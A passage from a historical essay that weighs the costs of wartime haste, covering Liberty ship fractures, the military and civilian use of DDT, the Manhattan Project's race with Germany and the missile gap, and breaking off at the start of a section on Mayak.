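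If American yards had built 10% less in 1942, the Allies would have had about 75 fewer ships of Liberty size by the end of that year. Fractures destroyed eight ships in the whole war. Bourneuf (1990) writes in *Workhorse of the Fleet* that the Allies often could not get munitions to the right place in time for lack of ships. Returning to rivets would probably have cut output by far more than 10%. Fillmore (2018), in *The Magnitude of Deck Fracture on WWII-Era Vessels*, quotes investigators who thought the yards could not have built so large a fleet so quickly without welding.

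Thompson's assumptions also allow a rough estimate of how much delay would have been worth accepting to prevent the fractures. He counts 103 Liberty ships with class I fractures and another 291 with class II. If these ships lost two months and one month of service respectively, the total is 497 ship-months, or about six days for each of the 2,580 standard Liberty ships. Adding the eight total losses, and supposing that each meant 2.5 years of lost service, raises the figure to about nine days. The estimate leaves out repeated fractures and repair labour. But counting cargo alone, a precaution that delayed every ship by two weeks would have reduced the amount carried by more than the fractures did.

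The fractures also killed 26 people. That is few compared with the thousands of merchant seamen who died in enemy attacks, and any delay that prolonged the shortage of ships would also have led to deaths. However, the low toll was partly luck. By mid-1944 the United States had fitted out more than 250 Liberty ships to carry troops or prisoners of war, often several hundred at a time. At the average rate of loss for all welded ships, there was roughly a one in three chance that at least one of 250 would be lost to a fracture, though not necessarily with passengers aboard. A single winter sinking could have killed many more people than all the actual failures did. In 1944 the Truman Committee recommended that Liberty ships carry troops or patients only in great emergencies, and only after strengthening.

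### Whether the ships could have been safer without delay

Tougher steel would have been hard to get in time. In 1949 the Ship Structure Committee, which continued the research after the war, wrote that buyers had not recognised notch sensitivity as an important quality when they bought the steel for one such ship. Its letter is printed with Williams and Meyerson (1949), *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan*. There had been some warning, because a welded bridge at Hasselt in Belgium broke in cold weather in March 1938, about a year after it opened. But even an engineer who understood the danger in 1941 would have needed a new specification, tests to enforce it, and mills able to meet it, when steel was already short and the ships were needed too soon to allow for all that.

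Rounding the hatch corners and riveting a few seams would probably have added much less than nine days per ship. Rounding a corner takes little extra work once the drawings are right, and a ship with a few riveted seams would have kept most of the benefits of welding. Engineers already knew that sharp corners concentrate stress, and in 1930 a professional journal had described cracks in the decks of the riveted liners *Leviathan* and *Majestic*.

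The planners left the details alone because their policy of "no changes" helped make mass production fast. They also had no practical experience of large welded hulls, so they could not easily have known in 1941 how much a square corner mattered. The delay in 1942 is harder to defend, because yards were still ignoring the planned order of welding when it seemed to slow them down, inspection was often lax, and dangerous fractures had begun to accumulate months before the *Schenectady* broke.

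The changes did not slow the yards when they finally came. While the builders were rounding the corners and adding the riveted bars, the average time to build a Liberty ship kept falling, from a little over 50 days in June 1943 to about 42 a year later. The Truman Committee reported that yards that had rushed past small details had learned that attending to them saved time.

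## DDT in wartime and after

The faults in the Liberty ships appeared within a few winters, but the harm from DDT, an insecticide that the US Army adopted in 1943, took about twenty years to become clear. Most of that harm came from uses that began after the war, so the decision to give DDT to armies in an emergency and the decision to sell it to farmers and householders as the emergency was ending have to be judged separately.

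### What DDT does and why armies wanted it

DDT kills insects on contact. It passes through the insect's outer covering and holds open the channels that let sodium into nerve cells, so the nerves fire again and again. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Brief Digest of Information on DDT* (1944), a restricted guide for crews fighting malaria mosquitoes, describes how the insect becomes frantic and tries to get away, then loses the use of its legs and wings and dies. People who treated barns usually found more dead flies 25 to 30 yards away than inside. DDT breaks down slowly, so one treatment keeps killing for three or four months. Pyrethrum, the flower extract in the Army's existing louse powder, stopped working much sooner.

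The chemist Othmar Zeidler first made DDT in 1874, but nobody knew that it killed insects until Paul Müller of Geigy, a Swiss company, tested it in 1939. Geigy gave samples to both sides in the war (Kinkela 2011, *DDT & the American Century*). The US Department of Agriculture received a sample in October 1942, and the Army put DDT on its supply lists the following May. According to an Ohio State University textbook, American factories made 1,000 pounds a month in 1943 and 3 million pounds a month by 1945.

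Armies wanted DDT to kill lice and mosquitoes. Body lice carry epidemic typhus, a bacterial disease that had killed millions of people in Eastern Europe around the end of the First World War. At the start of the Second World War, soldiers were still dusting themselves with naphthalene or smearing a jelly of mineral oil and soap along the seams of their clothes, according to Appalachian History's *Delousing soldiers on serbian front 1916* (2018). Mosquitoes carry malaria, which put about 21,000 Allied soldiers in hospital during the Sicilian campaign of 1943, compared with about 17,000 Allied battle casualties.

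### What the toxicologists found in 1944

Government scientists tested DDT on animals while the Army was already using it. Lillie and Smith (1944), in *Pathology of Experimental Poisoning in Cats, Rabbits, and Rats*, report that food containing 0.2% DDT killed all but one of a group of rats within 15 days. Rats survived on 0.1% for three months, but all seven examined afterward had marked fatty damage to the liver. At 0.05%, two of four rats had liver damage. Four of five rabbits fed 50 mg per kg of body weight daily, dissolved in olive oil, died within a month.

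Skin contact with dry DDT looked much safer. Lillie and Smith wrapped the shaved bodies of eleven rabbits in cloth full of DDT for 26 to 45 days and found only traces of liver damage. This test came closest to the conditions of a soldier wearing a dusted shirt. The Public Health Service's digest likewise described the dry powder as harmless to handle but warned that skin could absorb DDT from oily solutions.

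The digest gave the toxic oral dose for dogs as 0.1 to 0.2 g per kg, which would be 6 to 12 g for a 60 kg person if people were as sensitive as dogs. A dusting used about 23 g of powder, a tenth of it DDT, so someone who swallowed all of it would have taken 2.3 g, less than the toxic dose estimated from dogs. Later accidental poisonings suggested that people fall ill at closer to 0.01 g per kg, or 0.6 g for the same person, so swallowing a whole dusting would probably have made someone ill. But the powder mostly stayed on the clothes, and the team that dusted Naples saw no sign of poisoning.

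The scientists worried more about small doses over a long time. Smith and Stohlman (1945) wrote that their earlier experiments had shown that DDT was "quite toxic" and that its effect was cumulative. A Food and Drug Administration (FDA) group under Herbert Calvery concluded in 1944 that any safe level for long-term intake would be very low. In 1945 other FDA scientists reported in *Science* that dogs stored DDT in their fat and passed it into their milk.

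Accounts differ on how much of this the public heard. Bailey (2022), in *Ends and Means*, citing the historian Edmund Russell, writes that the testers' qualms were not publicized until long afterwards. But Conis (2016), in *DDT Disbelievers*, quotes an August 1944 *Time* article that described poisoned laboratory animals and called DDT "a definite health hazard". The warnings were public by then, months after the dusting of Naples.

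### The Naples epidemic

The Allies entered Naples on 1 October 1943. Air raids had driven much of the population into damp, crowded shelters, and the retreating Germans had opened two louse-ridden prisons where typhus had been circulating. In the popular account, DDT then stopped the typhus epidemic. *Looking Backward, Looking Forward*, a history of mosquito control, calls the powder's effect "miraculous".

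The best evidence is *Typhus Fever in Italy, 1943-1945, and Its Control with Louse Powder* (Soper, Davis and colleagues, 1947), written by the people who did the dusting. It reports 1,403 civilian cases in the city and 511 outside it, with 400 deaths. Fred Soper's team, from the Rockefeller Foundation, began dusting train passengers on 15 December. From the next day, workers also visited the homes of known patients and blew powder into the clothes of the family and neighbours. They opened the first public dusting stations on 28 December.

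| Week ending | People in Naples who fell ill | Dustings |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December | 224 | 8,864 |
| 2 January | 189 | 38,491 |
| 9 January | 137 | 228,174 |
| 16 January | 143 | 435,721 |
| 23 January | 117 | 353,870 |
| 30 January | 64 | 217,398 |

New cases peaked before the stations opened. Typhus symptoms take 10 to 12 days to appear, so most people who fell ill in the peak week had caught it by mid-December, when dusting had barely begun. By 26 December the team had given about 13,000 dustings in a city of at least 750,000 people. The stations therefore can't have started the decline in cases, though they probably helped to end the epidemic. The weekly numbers are imprecise because patients tended to date their illness to memorable days, and 45 of them named New Year's Day.

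Soper and colleagues accept that the stations came too late, and credit the dusting around known patients. They calculated an "epidemic potential", the number of people each day who were ill but not yet isolated or dusted, and found that it peaked about 15 days after this dusting began. The peak is weaker evidence than it looks, because patients left the count once they were dusted or sent to hospital. The number would have fallen as the teams found more patients, even if dusting did nothing to stop the spread.

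Soper and colleagues have better evidence that dusting worked from Fuorigrotta, a suburb of 11,000 people. Dusting around patients began there on 20 December. By 1 January 87 people had fallen ill, nearly all of them too early for dusting to have protected them. Only 19 more fell ill by the end of the month. If the earlier growth of 17.2% a day had continued, there would have been 368 undeclared cases on 9 January instead of 17. Soper and colleagues concede that they can't prove dusting was wholly responsible. The suburb's dusting station opened on 7 January, when the outbreak was nearly over.

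Typhus had infected only about 0.2% of the city's people, so the spread did not slow for lack of people to infect. The most likely causes are dusting, hospital isolation and the search for hidden cases. However, Soper and colleagues write that their teams did most of the early work with MYL, a pyrethrum powder, rather than DDT, and that MYL must therefore get the credit for the early results.

Even this is uncertain, because nobody can now say how much DDT and how much MYL the workers used. *Report on the Control of Typhus in Naples, Italy*, the team's field report from the first weeks, records that official stores held no DDT and that workers could not mix their own until 27 December. At about the same time, they found that many of the tins labelled MYL contained DDT.

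DDT is best compared with MYL, the working powder the Army would still have had without it. In early 1943, typhus stopped spreading in an Egyptian village after a team treated the people with MYL. DDT's advantages were that it kept killing lice as they hatched and did not depend on a scarce flower. These mattered for the millions of refugees and prisoners whom the Allies expected to treat in 1945, but probably made little difference in Naples in December 1943. New cases there had been falling since Christmas, but the newspaper report *Typhus in Naples* shows that on 13 January 1944 US Army headquarters in Cairo was still announcing that typhus was raging 50 times more strongly than in October.

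Bailey argues that the story of a single miracle product grew because the press, the military and the chemical companies all had reasons to tell it. The popular version left out contact tracing, quarantine and other insecticides. He also notes that Italian histories of the city barely mention the epidemic, which few residents had experienced as anything more than a puff of powder down the neck.

### Malaria among the troops

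DDT also came late to malaria control. Italy's first trial of spraying walls against mosquitoes began at Castel Volturno, north of Naples, on 17 May 1944, according to *Short History of Malaria and Its Eradication in Italy*. By then, armies in the Pacific were bringing malaria under control with mepacrine (Atabrine), a drug that suppresses the disease when taken daily. Tests on Australian volunteers had shown that the full dose worked, and commanders began punishing officers whose men skipped it. The malaria rate in the Australian army fell from about 740 cases per 1,000 men a year in December 1943 to about 26 in November 1944.

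DDT reached the Pacific in large amounts during that year, so it may have contributed to the later part of the fall in malaria. Armies also drained pools, oiled water and issued nets, and nobody ran a comparison that would separate the effects of these measures. The best-supported claim is that DDT made it easier to keep malaria down in camps and on newly captured islands after the drug had brought about most of the fall.

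The wartime decision was still sound given what officials knew. Typhus killed about one patient in five at Naples. The powder exposed people briefly, in the form that had proved safest in animal tests. The Army needed an insecticide it could make in any quantity, and if DDT had turned out to be useless, the Army would have lost some money.

### The release of 1945

In early August 1945, with the war in Europe over and Japan close to defeat, the War Production Board let manufacturers sell surplus DDT to civilians. The first sentence of the *Washington Post*'s report included the Board's warning against upsetting "the balance of nature." Manufacturers had been waiting for this market. In *Now It Can Be Told*, a 1944 statement, Geigy predicted that the chemical would revolutionize agriculture once the company had met the military's needs, but acknowledged that scientists were still investigating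 DDT's toxicity.

During the war, soldiers and refugees accepted a short exposure to DDT to avoid a deadly disease. Afterward, farmers sprayed whole fields from the air, season after season, and most of the people who breathed and ate the residue had not agreed to it. There was also no longer a deadline to justify skipping the long-term studies that toxicologists had asked for.

Conis describes two sisters in Claxton, Georgia, Dottie Colson and Mamie Plyler, who spent years writing to officials about planes that dusted the crops next to their farms. They reported sore throats, sick cows, and dead chickens and bees. Plyler objected that it was wrong "to kill one man's bees to make another man's peanuts". Lester Petrie, who ran industrial hygiene for the state health department, privately attributed their illnesses to imagination, but he was also asking manufacturers and federal scientists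 for safety data and getting little. Most of the data he had reflected military standards. The evidence doesn't show whether DDT made the sisters ill, partly because the planes probably sprayed other chemicals too.

Federal agencies mostly reassured people about DDT. Conis writes in *The History of DDT Shows Government Agencies Have Responsibility for Today's Skepticism* (History News Network) that five of them, including the FDA, the Army and the Department of Agriculture, joined the Pan American Sanitary Bureau, an international health body, in a statement that recent news had "misled and alarmed the public". She partly blames such statements for later distrust of official science. A 1947 law required manufacturers to register and label insecticides, but not to prove that they were safe.

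The wartime and postwar decisions on DDT overlap a little. In 1944 Congress paid for a malaria programme that sprayed DDT in more than half a million homes across the American South in its first year, although malaria there was already at a historic low. The emergency case for the programme was weak, and the programme helped make DDT familiar at home.

### Birds, resistance and the 1972 ban

DDT dissolves in fat but not in water, so animals store it faster than they get rid of it, and each predator takes in the DDT stored in everything it eats. Woodwell, Wurster and Isaacson measured this buildup in a Long Island salt marsh in 1967. They found 0.04 parts per million of DDT and its breakdown products in plankton and 75 parts per million in a ring-billed gull, nearly 1,900 times as much.

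The birds at the top of these chains suffered most. Derek Ratcliffe, a British biologist, compared eggshells from collections and reported in 1967 that peregrine falcons' shells had become abruptly thinner from the late 1940s. Feeding experiments then showed that DDE, a breakdown product of DDT, thins the shells of ducks and kestrels, and thin shells break under the parent. Peregrines stopped breeding in the eastern United States, and by 1963 only about 400 pairs of bald eagles nested in the country outside Alaska. Hunting and other insecticides, especially dieldrin, contributed to these declines, and in Britain dieldrin may have killed more peregrines than DDT did.

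Insects also evolved resistance. Houseflies were surviving DDT by 1947. In places such as Central America and India, heavy spraying of cotton and other crops also exposed malaria mosquitoes, which made DDT less effective against them. Dusting people with DDT also selected for resistance, and during the Korean War body lice resisted the powder that had made DDT famous.

In the late 1950s Marjorie Spock sued the government over aerial spraying of DDT on Long Island, and her case drew in the biologist Rachel Carson, as Conis recounts in an interview with The New Republic. Carson's *Silent Spring* came out in 1962. Ten years later the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned nearly all American uses of DDT, overruling its own hearing examiner, who had found that the benefits still justified them. By then American farmers had largely stopped using it because insects had become resistant. Their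 use had fallen from nearly 80 million pounds in 1959 to about 12 million a year in the early 1970s. The ban exempted disease control and exports.

### Human health and indoor spraying

DDT has killed very few people outright. The evidence of long-term harm is stronger than it was in 1972 but still incomplete. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed DDT as "probably carcinogenic", citing sufficient evidence in animals and limited evidence in people. The EPA's limit for daily intake, 0.0005 mg per kg, is still based on liver damage in rats, the same kind of damage that Lillie and Smith saw in 1944.

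The most worrying human studies follow California families whose blood researchers stored in the 1960s, when DDT use on farms and in homes was near its peak. Cohn and colleagues (2015) found that daughters of the most exposed mothers had almost four times the odds of breast cancer by age 52. Cirillo and colleagues (2021) reported that granddaughters of highly exposed women were two to three times as likely to be obese if the grandmother had not been overweight. These are associations in small groups, and other factors linked to DDT exposure could explain part of them. The result for granddaughters also needs repeating elsewhere.

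The case for continued use of DDT against malaria depends on spraying only indoor walls, where mosquitoes rest after biting. At the usual 2 g per square metre, a house with 200 square metres of wall needs 400 g. The DDT that Americans used in 1959 would have treated about 90 million such houses. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on persistent pollutants that took effect in 2004, generally bans DDT but allows this use, and the World Health Organization accepts it under conditions.

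South Africa is the usual example. It replaced DDT with other insecticides in 1996, and mosquitoes resistant to the replacements returned. KwaZulu-Natal province had about 42,000 malaria cases in 2000. The government brought DDT back, and the next year the province had fewer than 10,000, partly because it also introduced a better drug in 2001. But people in sprayed houses have far more DDT in their blood than most people, and many African mosquitoes now resist it. Where DDT still works and malaria is common, the trade resembles the wartime one, because the people at risk from DDT are also the ones it may save.

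### Which decision the damage belongs to

Most of the ecological damage came from DDT's release for civilian use in 1945 and the expansion that followed. If American factories had run at their 1945 peak for two full years and the armies had used everything they made, wartime use would have been 72 million pounds. Americans applied roughly 1.35 billion pounds at home before the ban, nearly twenty times as much, and most of it outdoors. Unlike the contamination from Mayak, which came directly from a hurried weapons programme, this damage came from choices people made after the wartime urgency had ended.

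Given what officials knew in 1945, they released DDT too broadly. Nobody could have predicted then that it would thin birds' eggshells, but officials did know that it built up in fat, appeared in milk, and killed bees and fish. That was reason enough to restrict aerial spraying and use on food crops until longer studies were finished. Keeping DDT off farms would also have done harm, because farmers would have gone on using lead and calcium arsenate, which are poisonous to people. The mistake grew in the 1950s, when use kept rising as evidence of harm accumulated.

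Some of DDT's defenders dispute that it did the damage, or argue that the campaign against DDT led to deaths by turning governments away from malaria spraying. In the interview *David Kinkela on DDT, American politics, and transnational history* (2013), Kinkela says that the argument by Carson's critics about malaria in Africa made no sense to him. The American ban never applied there, although donor pressure discouraged some governments from using DDT.

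A more serious objection is that the two decisions can't be fully separated. Russell (2001), in *War and Nature*, argues that war and pest control developed together, sharing chemicals, institutions and a language of extermination. On this view, the wartime programme built the factories, trained the sprayers and created the reputation that made the release of 1945 almost automatic. That is a good reason to attribute some of the damage to the war, but only a small part, because using DDT on soldiers and refugees did not require releasing it to crop-dusters. Officials lacked the legal power to refuse it, however. The War Production Board could withhold DDT only while it was scarce, and no agency could demand proof of safety before a farmer sprayed it.

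## The American atomic bomb and the race with Germany

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, began as a defence against a German weapon that nobody had seen, whereas the US Army adopted DDT to fight diseases its soldiers were already catching. Germany never tried to build a bomb on an industrial scale, and the Americans kept hurrying after most of their leaders had stopped believing that Germany was a rival. The project is the best-known candidate for a false race, though how well that description fits depends on the year.

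### The fear

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. Physicists who had fled Hitler knew how able their former colleagues were, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. In March 1940 two refugees in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out that a small lump of nearly pure uranium-235 would explode. Uranium-235 is the form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium.

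American fears of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, just as the United States moved from research to building. In June Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". The historian Alex Wellerstein points out on his blog Nuclear Secrecy that Compton had no intelligence about German work. He assumed that the Germans were as capable as the Americans and had perhaps started earlier. This was a cautious assumption, but it also supported the larger programme he wanted.

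### What Germany was doing

An atomic bomb can use uranium-235, which takes enormous factories to separate from ordinary uranium, or plutonium, which a reactor makes from ordinary uranium. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) uses the Manhattan Project's costs and timetable to assess whether Germany could have built either kind. It concludes that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, and that a few plutonium bombs might have been ready in 1944, but only if Germany had begun a well-organised crash project by about mid-1940.

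Germany never began a comparable programme to build a bomb. Its wartime nuclear research cost an estimated 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. Germany made about 14 tonnes of uranium metal during the war, while a single American pilot reactor held 100 tonnes. The Germans also had no equivalent of Frisch and Peierls's calculation, so officials never had a scientific basis for deciding whether to build a bomb.

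Historians disagree about how to describe Germany's work on the bomb. The Max Planck Society, in *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*, dates the end of the idea to June 1942, when the physicist Werner Heisenberg expressed his doubts to a delegation looking for new weapons. Popp and colleagues reply that there was no bomb programme to abandon. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, thinks the scientists did as much as they could with what they had. But nobody in this dispute claims that Germany made an industrial effort. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb*, observes that the German and American programmes moved in opposite directions between autumn 1941 and mid-1942. The Germans decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, while the Americans decided that one might be ready in time.

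### What the Allies could have known

Some writers claim that Britain knew in 1942 that Germany was unlikely to build a bomb. According to Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a Norwegian source reported that all the heavy water from the Vemork plant, which the Germans wanted for reactors, was going to just two addresses, one of them an academic institute. This suggested experimental work, but a large project would also have started that way. Arnold Kramish's 1986 book *The Griffin* adds that Paul Rosbaud, a British spy in German scientific publishing, reported the decision to give up on a bomb. *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*, a conference abstract, calls Kramish's revelations thinly documented.

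The better evidence came from German journals, which published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many of them by the people a bomb project would have needed. Peierls went through the journals for British intelligence, and in August 1942 he and Klaus Fuchs, a colleague who later turned out to be a Soviet spy, reported that they had found little to worry about. The papers could have been a deception, and in March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bombs, warned that one of them might be.

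By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that Germany was making no real progress toward a bomb. Agents could follow Heisenberg's movements easily, and they saw no sign of factories. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he agreed a German bomb was unlikely but could not treat this as final, because the evidence was indirect and Germany reportedly had enough uranium. He was right that failing to find a project did not prove there was none, but he also knew from his own plants how hard one would be to hide.

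Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told congressmen in February 1944 that the country was probably in a race. In June he spoke of the race in the past tense. The Alsos mission followed the armies into Europe to seize laboratories and papers, and in November its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves seems not to have been fully convinced until the following spring.

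Groves therefore had good reason for doubt in 1942, but less excuse for knowing so little. He appointed his own intelligence group only in late 1943, more than a year after the Army took over the project. A few dozen people reading journals and questioning spies would have cost very little compared with the $2 billion the government spent on the bomb.

### Why the programme did not slow

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, left on Christmas Eve 1944 because the German threat had gone. No other scientist is known to have resigned for that reason. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article, he says the reason colleagues most often gave him for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in Japan, or feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let somebody else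 decide how their work would be used.

Rotblat also recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He was recalling a private remark forty years later, but the project's purpose had clearly begun to change before that dinner. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project discussed the Japanese fleet as a first target.

By 1944 the government had also committed most of the money. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who coordinated the war economy, warned Roosevelt that the project would face a relentless investigation if it failed. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that his laboratory had never pushed harder to speed up the work than in the months after Germany surrendered.

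In 1942 nobody wrote down what evidence about Germany would justify slowing the bomb project, and by 1944 the people best placed to ask whether to slow it had other reasons for continuing. The swine flu officials of 1976 got into similar difficulty because they had not decided in advance what evidence would change their plan.

### What the haste endangered

Most of the danger to the public came after the German threat had faded. Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, began extracting plutonium in December 1944, a month after Samuel Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb. The first test explosion, Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

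Hanford's builders were careful about safety in some respects. They chose a remote site, and operators handled the irradiated fuel by remote control from behind thick concrete. The chemical company DuPont also gave each reactor about 2,000 channels for uranium, although the physicists thought 1,500 would be enough. When the first reactor started in September 1944, xenon, a by-product of fission, absorbed so many neutrons that the reaction stopped. Engineers overcame this by loading uranium into the extra channels, so DuPont's caution may have saved months of redesign.

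Hanford traded safety for speed mainly by shortening the time it let fuel cool. Fuel fresh from the reactor contains iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland and loses half its radioactivity every eight days. In 1945 workers often dissolved fuel after only some weeks of cooling, and the iodine went up the chimneys as gas. Hanford released roughly 700,000 curies of iodine-131 between 1944 and 1951, most of it in 1945.

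Another 40 days of cooling would have cut the iodine in each batch to 1/32 of its level, because the iodine halves every eight days. It would have delayed the first plutonium by 40 days, but later batches would have arrived at the same rate. The short wait therefore made a plutonium bomb available in early August instead of mid-September, at most. A study of about 3,400 people who had lived near Hanford as children found no more thyroid disease among those with higher estimated doses, though it could have missed a small effect.

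Hanford's liquid waste went into underground tanks with a single wall of ordinary steel, because stainless steel was scarce. About 55 million gallons of waste remain in 177 tanks. The US Department of Energy has already spent $65 billion on the clean-up, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE report says Hanford cleanup costs $72 billion above 2022 estimate*. In 2025 it estimated that finishing the work would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion, with active work lasting until 2086, according to GAO's *Hanford Cleanup* (2026). That estimate is very uncertain. GAO has calculated that setting the remaining less radioactive waste in a concrete-like grout could save up to $210 billion.

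Most of the waste behind these sums came after the wartime rush, though people often cite them as its price. Each of the three wartime reactors made about 190 grams of plutonium a day at its rated power. Even if all three had run at that power from first start-up to Japan's surrender, they would have made about 180 kg, less than 0.3% of the roughly 67 tonnes that Hanford produced by the late 1980s. Temporary tanks were a defensible choice in 1943, but managers in peacetime kept building single-walled tanks until the 1960s, even after some had begun to leak.

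Trinity exposed people to fallout without their knowing that a test was taking place. Physicists had dismissed the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but doctors on the project expected radioactive dust to fall on nearby ranches. The Army stationed soldiers to evacuate residents if radiation readings passed a set limit, but moved nobody. Five days after the test, Stafford Warren, the project's chief doctor, advised Groves to hold any future test at least 150 miles from where people lived.

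In 2020 researchers at the US National Cancer Institute estimated that fallout from the test would cause 80 to 530 extra thyroid cancers and 210 to 460 other solid cancers among people who lived in New Mexico at the time. The Army was in a hurry partly because President Truman wanted the result for his meeting with Stalin at Potsdam, which opened the next day. But it could have warned the ranchers without delaying the test, and it kept quiet to protect the secrecy of the bomb, so haste explains only part of the harm.

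### Whether it paid off

If the aim was to get the bomb before Germany did, the haste made no difference, because Germany was not building one and surrendered before the Americans had theirs.

If the benefit of speed was ending the war with Japan, whether it paid off depends on what Japan would have done without the bombs. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, killing about 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of 1945. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August, and Japan announced its surrender a week later. A programme six months slower would not have produced a bomb before the invasion that American commanders had planned for 1 November.

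In *Downfall* (1999), Richard Frank argues from intercepted Japanese messages that the army was preparing to fight an American invasion and that no acceptable surrender was near. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa's *Racing the Enemy* (2005) gives more weight to the Soviet attack, which ended Japan's hope that Moscow would mediate. Gar Alperovitz has argued since 1965 that American leaders knew Japan was close to surrender and used the bomb partly to impress the Soviets. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 even without the bombs, the Soviet attack or an invasion, though later historians have questioned whether its interviews support this.

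If Frank is right, the haste may have saved more lives than the bombs took, counting soldiers on both sides and civilians dying under Japanese occupation. It shortened the war by a few months at most if the survey was right. The shocks came too close together for anyone to separate their effects with confidence.

The programme can also be defended as insurance against a German bomb, and this defence is strong for 1942. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a German monopoly on the bomb would have killed a million people, that an American bomb had an even chance of preventing this, and that hurrying would kill 1,000. If *p* is the chance that Germany was close to a bomb, hurrying would save an expected *p* × 500,000 lives, so it was worthwhile if *p* exceeded 0.2%. Compton and his colleagues had good reason to put *p* far higher. After November 1944, when Goudsmit had found no German bomb programme,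 *p* was probably below 0.2%, and any further haste needed a different justification.

This calculation leaves out the arms race that followed, which some people foresaw. The physicist Niels Bohr was already talking to Rotblat at Los Alamos about a nuclear contest between East and West. Nobody can reliably estimate the harm from that race, but including it would raise how likely a German bomb had to be for the programme to be justified.

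### The missile gap

Fifteen years later, Americans believed they were losing another race. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to America in about half an hour, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. According to a later CIA account (1975), American analysts judged that the Soviet missile programme had extremely high priority and was perhaps a crash effort. They feared that by 1961 the Soviets would be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

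The estimates fell quickly once better evidence came in, much of it from the first spy satellites. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) record each agency's predictions from a year earlier. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* reprints the estimate of September 1961 that ended the argument.

| Date of estimate | Who made it | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 |
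|---|---|---|
| 1960 | US Air Force | 200 |
| 1960 | CIA | 150 |
| 1960 | US Army and Navy | 50 |
| Mid-1961 | Agencies jointly | 50 to 100 |
| September 1961 | Agencies jointly | 10 to 25 |

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on the problem at the RAND Corporation, later wrote that the true number was four. The United States had about 40. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, had the highest estimate, and the services with less to gain were closer to the truth. People in the government could see this disagreement in 1960, and it was a reason to be cautious about the higher figures.

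The American response to Sputnik also endangered people. The United States stationed medium-range Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey. Lightning struck the Italian sites four times between October 1961 and August 1962, and in two of the strikes, gas that boosts the explosion flowed into the core of a warhead, partly arming it. No warhead detonated. The United States later agreed to remove the missiles in Turkey as part of the deal that ended the Cuban missile crisis.

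### Belfield's reading of the two races

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argues that the bomb and the missile gap involved the same mistake. In both cases, he writes, brilliant and well-meaning experts wrongly believed that they were racing a totalitarian enemy, and their main achievement was to make a dangerous weapon arrive sooner. He suggests that they sped up the bomb by perhaps a decade and ICBMs by about five years. He advises being highly confident that a rival is racing before joining a race, and he meant this as a warning about artificial intelligence. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a US commission has since urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI.

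Belfield is right about the rivals, but his estimates of the time are weak. The basic physics of fission was public by 1939, a British committee judged a bomb feasible in 1941, and the Soviet Union would probably have continued its own project. Belfield replies in effect that no peacetime government would have spent so much, which is plausible but can't be tested. His figure for missiles is harder to accept. President Eisenhower gave the Atlas ICBM the highest national priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik, so the supposed gap mainly affected how many missiles America built and how soon it put them on alert. The Soviets were also building ICBMs, though slowly. By October 1963 they had 105 to 120 launchers in service, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, while the CIA had predicted 400 for that summer.

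Belfield's rule would also have been dangerous in 1942. The Manhattan Project took about three years from its formal start to produce bombs. If Germany had begun a crash programme in mid-1940, it might have had a few bombs in 1944. An American government that waited for proof until the end of 1943 would have had none until late 1946. Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew, so "mistake" is a misleading word for the 1942 decision. A government in that position could start at once, spend heavily on finding out what the rival was doing, and set dates for reconsidering the pace.

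His comparison is more convincing about what happened after the evidence arrived. President Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, but his officials knew by autumn 1961 that it did not exist. They still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

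## The Soviet atomic bomb and the contamination from Mayak

The Soviet Union had better reason than the United States to believe it was in a nuclear race, because its rival had already dropped two atomic bombs. In August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put Lavrenti Beria, his secret police chief, in charge of a crash programme. The programme exploded its first bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. The plutonium came from Mayak, a closed plant in the southern Urals whose waste exposed tens of thousands of villagers to radiation. Most of this contamination came after the 1949 test, although people often cite it as harm done to get the first bomb.

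### Building the plant

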